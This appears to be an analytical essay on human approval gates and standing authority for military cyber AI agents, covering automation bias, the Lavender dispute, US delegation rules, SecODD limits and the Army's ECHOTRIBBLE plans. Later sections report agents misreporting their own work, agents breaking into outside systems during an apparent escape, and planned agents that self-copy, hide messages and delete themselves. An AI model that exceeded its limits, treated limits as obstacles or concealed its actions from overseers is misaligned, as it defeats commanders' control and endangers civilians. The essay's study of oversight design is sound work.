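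More accurate agents may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen an agent get 200 cases right has less reason to check the next one carefully. Too much distrust can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

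### The dispute over Israel's targeting in Gaza

The best-known reports of hurried approval in war concern Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli armed forces reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call broke the story in April 2024. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Another Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

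The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage. According to Ynetnews, the IDF later told the Washington Post that such tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

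*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the disputed claims without access to the military's systems. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

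*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts partly consistent. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say people did. Both could be accurate, since busy staff do not always follow a directive. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers refused approval would be much better evidence than either account.

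If the officers' account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Confirming that a target is male would miss most of the system's errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would still pass. Adding reviewers to do the same check would not catch those errors. A fuller check would have needed far more staff, since reviewing 1,000 names takes less than six hours at 20 seconds each but nearly 170 hours at ten minutes each.

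If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision came earlier, when a commander chose how much confidence was enough. The same could happen with the depot agent. If an officer allows it to treat any identification made with more than 90% confidence as certain, that choice affects every later request, and the people who approve those requests may never learn about it.

### When the agent's account is wrong

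An approver who lacks the skill to judge a change can also fail with plenty of time. The Cipher Brief cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica reported on in 2025. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, Microsoft had American staff enter changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering.

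The article presents this as a dilemma for anyone reviewing an AI system's work. There is little point in using the AI if the reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. This holds when checking the work takes as long as doing it, but checking is often faster. The agent may need ten hours to find a route through the hosting firm, while an officer with the firm's customer list can find the hospital on it in two minutes. The officer has then checked the fact that matters most to the patients, that the hospital is a customer of the firm, without checking the agent's technical reasoning.

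The officer needs that list because agents can report their own work incorrectly, as they did in the 2025 campaign. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the campaign still broke into several networks, so a commander can't assume that an agent that can enter a network will describe it accurately.

Many of those false reports lost the attackers time but were easy to discover, because a stolen password that doesn't work fails at the first attempt. A military approver has to worry about errors that are discovered too late. If the agent wrongly reports that only the depot uses a storage system, nothing will go wrong when the officer approves the request, and the error may be discovered only when the hospital loses its records.

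Such errors make a quick approval look better than it is. Suppose 5% of requests leave out a group of civilians the action could affect. An approver who reads only the agent's account will miss nearly all these omissions, whether the review takes 30 seconds or an hour. The longer review would produce a more careful judgement of the facts in the file, but the file would still be incomplete. A force that measured its reviews only by their length might therefore overestimate how strong a check they provide.

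### Choosing a remedy

Reducing the number of gates helps most when there are too many requests. If a force cuts eight gates to four, the agent works about twice as long between stops and each reviewer can handle nearly twice as many operations. But each approval then covers more, and the approver has to predict further ahead. In the depot example, merging the first two decisions, about entering the hosting firm and about using its shared storage, would remove one review, but someone would have to approve using the storage before knowing whether the agent needed it.

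If approvers have never refused a request at a gate, every request may have been sound, or the approvers may not have checked properly. As with Gersten's requests to exceed the casualty limit, the approval record can't establish which, so it doesn't justify removing the gate.

Better case files reduce the time an approver needs. A good file for the storage request would fit on a page and list what has changed since the last approval, who else uses the equipment, and what is still unknown. The agent's recommendation should come last, so that the approver can record a provisional answer before reading it, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Doing so would take perhaps half a minute and might reduce automation bias, although nobody seems to have tested it on military approvals. But an agent that writes clear, confident files will persuade people just as easily when it is wrong.

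Only evidence from another source can guard against a false file, and gathering it is slow, but much of the work can happen while the agent is busy. If intelligence staff start an hour-long check of the hosting firm's customers as soon as the agent lists the firm as a possible route, they may finish before it asks to enter. The agent then waits only for the six-minute decision. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the staff's workload. It also helps less with a faster agent, because one that asks for approval after 15 minutes would still wait 45 minutes for the check to finish.

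More staff would help with queues and with gathering evidence, but if only the commander may approve the shutdown, extra analysts can't approve it unless the commander delegates the decision. Round-the-clock cover is also expensive, because a week has 168 hours and one post needs at least five people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave or illness. A force without night cover should count the night as part of the review time, since a request that arrives at 23:00 may wait nine hours.

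Before choosing, a force could test its approvers with false requests, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures to see whether screeners notice. For a cyber agent, the test might be a well-written request that omits a hospital from the list of affected customers, even though the hospital appears in the independent evidence. The gate works well if approvers catch nine such requests in ten, but if they catch only two, the force can give them more time and see whether the result improves. The tests might also keep approvers alert, since Lyell and Coiera found fewer automation bias errors when a system's accuracy varied. They add to the workload, however, and the software would have to ensure that approving a test request never released a real tool.

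Testing would also show how short a review can be before approvers start missing mistakes. If approvers need 20 minutes to find the missing hospital and the agent can safely wait only five, a gate at that point gives little protection. The commander should then move the decision to an earlier point where the agent can wait, set limits in advance on what the agent may do alone, or find another way to disable the server.

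## Approval given in advance and the limits set on it

If an agent can safely wait only five minutes for an approval that takes 20, a commander can still make the decision by approving the action in advance. Armed forces already do this with standing approvals. For example, a warship's crew decides when to switch its Phalanx gun to automatic. The gun then fires at objects whose speed and course match an incoming missile's, because waiting for a sailor to approve each burst would take too long.

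Someone who gives a standing approval has to predict the cases it will cover instead of judging each one, so a mistake in the criteria will recur in every case that fits them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules, but the British inquiry found that the criteria for that class of missile, which the Tornado met, were too broad for the threat from Iraq.

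### At home and abroad

US doctrine allows standing orders for the first defensive moves on the military's own networks. The Army's Project Griffin, a pilot programme for defensive agents, shows how detailed such orders may become. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the agents would carry out seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to software repairs. Administrators would set the confidence an agent needs for each level of response. They could also use a switch to stop pending higher-level actions within seconds, and an undo function to reverse commands the agents had already triggered.

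These controls suit a defender, whose administrators can reverse a command or ask a colleague what a server is for. But the confidence threshold should rise with the harm a wrong action would do. An agent that is 95% sure may reasonably block one suspicious laptop for an hour, but the same confidence is poor grounds for disconnecting a headquarters during a battle.

Outside its own networks, the military needs more specific orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it crucial to establish who is behind a threat before acting beyond the defended network, except in authorised self-defence. Cyber Command prepares for operations in foreign cyberspace but conducts them only when directed. The boundary between the military's networks and other people's isn't entirely clear, because many of the Pentagon's critical functions run on commercial equipment over which it has no direct authority. An agent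 with standing permission to isolate servers the military treats as its own could cut off a contractor's other customers.

In time-sensitive targeting, which forces use against fleeting targets abroad, the commander settles most questions in advance, but someone still decides whether to engage when the target appears. The preparation makes this final approval quicker. A standing approval removes the final step altogether, so its limits have to cover any problem the final approver would have noticed.

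### Who may authorise a US cyber operation

The rules on who may approve operations abroad have changed several times since 2012. In October of that year, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a secret order that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy.

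PPD-20 also gave the defence secretary standing approval to order emergency defensive action abroad if an attack threatened imminent loss of life or major damage and there was no time to reach the president. Ordinary network defence had to be insufficient, and the action had to be non-lethal, limited in size and duration, and unlikely to have significant consequences itself. These limits would suit an agent fairly well, except for the last, because predicting whether a foreign government will retaliate requires political judgement, and an agent inside a server has little evidence on which to base it.

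Operation Glowing Symphony showed how much a general permission can leave undecided. In November 2016, Cyber Command broke into accounts that Islamic State used to distribute propaganda, locked out their owners and deleted material. Nobody in Washington disputed that Islamic State was a legitimate target, but some of the material was on servers in countries outside the war zone, including allied ones, and the agencies disagreed about whether to tell those governments first. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Pentagon leaders thought their existing authority was enough and feared leaks, while the State Department, the CIA and the FBI worried about losing the allies' cooperation. The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six.

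The operators also had to prove that they could damage only what they intended. According to NPR's 2019 account, they spent months on small missions to show that they could remove Islamic State's files from a server that also held something as important as hospital records. The problem at the hosting firm was similar. A force might earn a standing approval in the same way, by demonstrating the skill that the approval will rely on.

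The operation's results show the risk of approval that lasts too long. The New York Times reported that Islamic State restored much of the material or moved it to other servers. An agent ordered to "remove the group's propaganda" would presumably have followed the material, perhaps into a sixteenth country that nobody had notified, and so decided a diplomatic question that had divided the cabinet.

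In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20's approval process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. The memorandum let the Pentagon start some operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations.

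When the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022, Representative Mike Gallagher objected in a statement published by WisPolitics that the military needed its speed and agility to deter Russia. SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* quotes a narrower complaint, about adding input from other agencies "in the midst of the execution phase". This complaint is stronger, since a dispute like the one over Glowing Symphony does the most damage when an operation is already under way. But it is a reason to consult other agencies earlier rather than to leave them out.

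Press reports later in 2022 suggested that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. The second Trump administration planned another review, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), and Lawfare mentions a reported plan to update NSPM-13. Because the memorandum is classified, the administration could have changed it without announcing it publicly.

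For private companies, the August 2026 memorandum on foreign cybercriminal groups requires officials to review every "operations package" and approve it in writing, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). This gives officials closer control than a standing approval only if each package is narrow. If a package allows an agent to disrupt a group's servers over three weeks, one signature may cover thousands of actions. The public summary doesn't specify how much one package can include.

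Under all these rules, one person passes decisions to another. When the president delegates authority to the defence secretary, the secretary can hesitate, ask a diplomat, or refuse to use it. An officer who signs a standing approval for an agent decides in advance every case that fits the limits, without passing the decision to a second person.

### What the order has to fix

In the depot case, a repeat shutdown is the best candidate for standing approval. The commander has approved stopping the scheduling server for 12 hours, but the depot's administrators may restart it after three. If the agent had to ask again each time, the depot might dispatch several loads of missiles while staff prepared the request. The commander could instead use the order approving the first shutdown to let the agent repeat it within limits.

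| What the order fixes | Possible wording | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and networks | The validated scheduling server, reached only by the approved route | Following the scheduling work to a machine in another country |
| Effects | Stop the scheduling program; delete and alter nothing else | Wiping the server because that also stops the program |
| Duration and number | Until 18:00 today; no more than two shutdowns in total | Continuing after the commander's purpose has passed |
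| Return to a person | Ask if the server has new users or fails to restart properly | Treating a changed server as the one the board validated |
| Lost contact | Start no new shutdown; end any current one on time | Acting on an order that the commander has withdrawn |
| Record | Send each action to a log that the agent cannot edit | Having only the agent's own account afterwards |

The limit of two shutdowns is based on their combined risk. Suppose each shutdown has an independent 5% chance of disrupting the hosting firm's shared machine, and the commander will accept a total risk of 10%. Two shutdowns carry a combined risk of 9.75%, and a third would raise it to about 14%. Without a maximum number, the total risk under a standing approval would grow with every use and could exceed what the commander accepted.

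The agent needs different instructions for losing contact before and after an effect. If it loses contact before shutting down a server, doing nothing is usually safest, because the commander may have called the operation off. After the shutdown, doing nothing would leave the server down indefinitely, so the agent should restore it at the agreed time without waiting for a message, if it still has access. The instructions should also set how long a silence counts as lost contact, because a limit of ten seconds would interrupt the agent constantly and a limit of a day would outlast the permission.

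The conditions that return the decision to a person should cover missing information as well as evidence of a problem. The rule "If a civilian organisation is using the server, ask a person" won't stop an agent that can't tell who is using it. "Continue only if the last check found no new users, and that check is less than an hour old" is safer because the agent must also stop when the check is missing or out of date.

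### Stuxnet's conditions and its spread

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, was an early case of limits written before launch. It checked for particular industrial equipment before acting, it was to stop spreading after 24 June 2012, and a copy on a removable drive could infect only three computers.

The limits on the program's effect mostly worked, but the limits on its spread did not. By late September 2010, the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Researchers had discovered the program in June 2010, ending the operation's secrecy two years before the program's end date. An end date stops a program from spreading indefinitely, but it doesn't help if the program goes wrong in the first month.

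Limiting how many copies each copy can make also limits the total much less than it seems to. If every copy can make three more, one original becomes 364 copies after five rounds. Stuxnet's limit applied to each drive, and nothing prevented an infected computer from infecting another drive. An order for an agent that copies itself should therefore cap the total number of copies, and developers need a way to enforce the cap when copies can't communicate.

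Stuxnet's conditions were fixed code, so its makers could test before launch whether it would act on the wrong equipment, whereas an agent based on a language model has to interpret an instruction such as "affect only military scheduling" and may interpret it differently on different machines. A force can recover some of Stuxnet's precision by coding the strictest conditions into the tool that causes the effect and leaving the agent to interpret only the less dangerous instructions.

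### SecODD's limits for defensive agents

SecODD, the proposal by Kang and colleagues for defensive agents, borrows from rules for self-driving cars. A car may have permission to drive itself only on certain roads and in certain weather, and engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. SecODD defines a similar domain for a cyber agent by listing which systems it may affect, when it may act, how sensitive the data may be, and which actions it may take. In one example, the agent may isolate ordinary test machines but needs two people's approval for systems that serve customers.

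The agent also has four modes: advising only, taking reversible actions automatically, taking high-impact actions with authority given in advance and a review afterwards, and halting. An operator must be able to halt it through at least two independent channels. If a recovery fails in rehearsal, the agent loses its authority to act automatically until staff have tested the recovery again. That rule is worth copying, since a plan for undoing damage can become outdated without anyone noticing.

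Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In the first, an agent sees a server renaming many files, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. Administrators were moving the files as part of approved work, but nobody had told the agent. The researchers class the action as outside the agent's domain because its limits contained no information about the move. They would restrict the agent to giving advice whenever such information is missing. In the second failure, clocks drift after maintenance, many people's login codes stop working, and the agent responds to a supposed attack by locking out the whole organisation. Here, the researchers would remove the agent's power to impose a lockout of that kind.

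They also propose a score for how strongly an incident points to the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (action outside the limits) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (safeguards missing)

The first and last terms in brackets are each 1 if true and 0 if false. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. If all the weights are 1, an action within the limits scores 0.1 when every safeguard is in place and the chance of timely intervention is 90%. An action outside the limits scores 2.8 when safeguards are missing and the chance of timely intervention is 20%.

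P is the most useful part of the framework, because an organisation can estimate it from drills and from records of how quickly staff respond. Others can then check that number when the organisation claims that "a human was on the loop". But the evidence for the framework as a whole is thin, because the passes and failures follow from the researchers' own scenarios and nobody has measured the framework on a working security team.

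An attacking force could adopt the four lists, the modes and the two halt channels, but it would have more trouble getting the information that keeps the limits current. A defender can connect the agent to its own maintenance calendar, whereas the depot's administrators won't tell an attacker when they are moving their scheduling.

### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

Army Cyber Command's governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. It is the clearest public example of people giving agents standing approval. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the military's networks every day. The command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, said staff met daily to decide which risks a person should accept and which an agent could, and that so far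 "humans are all responsible for risk".

The human-in-the-loop rule that Eubank described on 12 October, as Ceder reported, is not meant to be permanent. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, quotes Eubank asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The command trains each agent for a job a person would normally do, starts it with narrow permissions, and widens them as the agent improves.

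Armies have long widened new soldiers' permissions gradually, which is better than granting everything at once. However, an agent retrains after staff correct its mistakes, so the board's approvals, like a legal review, should lapse after substantial changes until someone repeats the tests. Public accounts don't describe who sits on the board, what evidence it requires or how it withdraws a permission.

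Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank's staff are also working out the Army's possible "risk continuum". If agents gain more freedom when a conflict starts, the most important approval is an officer's declaration that it has started, because that could widen every agent's permissions at once. The declaration should therefore expire unless somebody renews it.

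### The ECHOTRIBBLE documents

Four days before Eubank's statement, the command's technology centre and a partner organisation picked a company's bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that would work with much less supervision. Stanciuc reported that, according to a public description, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". This doesn't necessarily conflict with Eubank's statement, because he was describing current work and ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan.

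*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents the command circulated to possible contractors, which say the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would navigate networks and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it.

Under an order to neutralise the depot's scheduling server, the agent could stop it for 12 hours or permanently destroy its data. Stopping the server might be a proportionate way to delay some missiles, but destroying its data might erase records that the hospital's supplier keeps on the same machine. A standing approval would have to name the effect, because "neutralise" leaves the most important choice to the agent.

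According to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article, the Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack. The agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they did send, and delete themselves when finished. Public slides from a June event include an example in which the software reaches a laptop, finds other devices on its network and makes a copy of itself adapted to each type.

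The triggers suggest that the command does intend to set some limits in advance. But the public accounts leave several questions unanswered:

- Does a trigger allow the agent to act, or only to ask a person?
- May the agent choose its own targets, or must it find ones that a board has validated?
- Who approves its passage through civilian networks?
- How many copies may it make, and when must they all stop?
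- What does it do if it loses contact before it has finished?

The command didn't answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't explain this either, since it excludes cyberspace.

Secrecy also makes it harder to keep a record. An agent that sends few messages and then deletes itself may leave nothing to show which machines it touched. Its developers could have it send a short, encrypted record first, but each message increases the risk of discovery. A commander might accept an incomplete record for one narrow action against a validated server, but if the agent chooses its own route and copies itself, an incomplete record could leave the force unable to find out whether the operation had harmed anyone.

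These documents come from an early stage, and the final specification may include approval points that they don't mention. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, notes that it wasn't clear whether the command had obtained any working tool. The slides give a prototype date of about 23 November, roughly six months after work was due to start. That date was probably unrealistic, because the chosen company was still waiting for a contract in mid-October.

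### Whether agents stay within their limits

The most serious objection to standing approval is that an agent may ignore or get around its limits. This happened in 2026, when, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, agents that nobody had told to attack anything broke into Australian government computers and systems at the AI company Hugging Face, uploaded malicious software to the code distribution service RubyGems, and tried to hack the US Education Department.

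The Hugging Face break-in was part of the escape described by Just Security, in which OpenAI's models entered other companies' systems while pursuing a narrow test task. An agent at the depot could behave similarly. If the approved route is blocked and the agent could go through another customer's machine instead, it may treat the limit as an obstacle to completing the shutdown.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, said that current systems lack the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. Marcellino also saw a real chance that they would pursue goals in unintended ways if the software around them was badly built.

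Eubank told the October conference that none of the command's agents had strayed, and credited a tight framework. That is relevant evidence, but it concerns closely watched agents on the Army's own networks, and the command has deliberately avoided the most advanced commercial models. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many missions the agents have completed. Assume that any straying would have been noticed. If the agents had completed 100 missions without straying, the true rate of straying could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 such missions, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3%.

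The break-ins are strong evidence against limits that depend on the agent's cooperation, and moderate evidence against technical barriers that nobody has tested against a model of the same ability. A force should still set limits, but it should assume that some barriers will fail and combine them so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. At the depot, an agent that leaves its approved route should still have no tool for stopping other machines, and should lose its connection to headquarters. Separate software, rather than the agent, should detect the departure and tell a person.

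If a force can't build such barriers for an operation, it shouldn't grant a standing approval for that operation. Asking for approval at each gate wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent that ignores limits can also ignore a gate. The force would have to use a simpler program or human operators instead.

### Responsibility for an act that nobody foresaw

Suppose everything works as designed but causes harm that nobody foresaw. The depot restarts its server, and the agent stops it again, as the order allows. This second stop corrupts a file that also controls the refrigeration in a civilian vaccine store, which the depot had connected to the server the previous evening. The agent stayed within its limits, and the log is complete.

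Under SecODD, the deploying organisation's score would be close to zero if there was a good chance of human intervention, because no safeguard failed. Kang and colleagues intend the score to guide an investigation, not to determine damages, and they examine other participants' duties separately. However, SecODD treats the limits as given, so an organisation could lower its score by setting them so widely that hardly any action falls outside them.

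The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. In his example, the programmers warned that the weapon might make its own choices, the commander couldn't control those choices, and nobody can punish a machine. The argument has some force in criminal law, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the commander had neither.

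It is less convincing about responsibility in general. The commander could have required a further check before the agent acted, but chose not to. A person who delegates should answer for whether the limits were reasonable, given the harm that the staff foresaw or could have foreseen with reasonable effort. If the depot often connected new systems to its server, it was careless to give an order that didn't require a fresh check before the second shutdown. If the depot had never made such a connection before and the staff couldn't have detected it, the harm may have been an accident for which no individual deserves blame.

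Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for the official acts of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Whether the agent stayed within its limits may decide which officer is at fault, but it gives the government no defence against the other state's claim if the act was unlawful. PostQuantum argues that operations by private companies under the August memorandum would also count as acts of the United States, because the government directs and supervises them.

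Those companies must each provide a $1 million bond, which they may forfeit if they break their contracts. The bond seems to give them a reason to stay within an approved operation, but it may pay nothing towards harm that the approved operation causes. Reporting rules can also miss harm caused by an operation that stays within its limits. Just Security recommends stricter reporting to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. The spoiled vaccines wouldn't trigger such a report, so serious civilian harm should require one whether or not the agent broke a rule.

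Responsibility is also hard to assign if the order names only the person who launched the agent. The officer on duty at the second shutdown may not have helped write the limits, and the commander who approved them may have moved to another post. The record should name both, along with whoever last decided to keep the approval in force.
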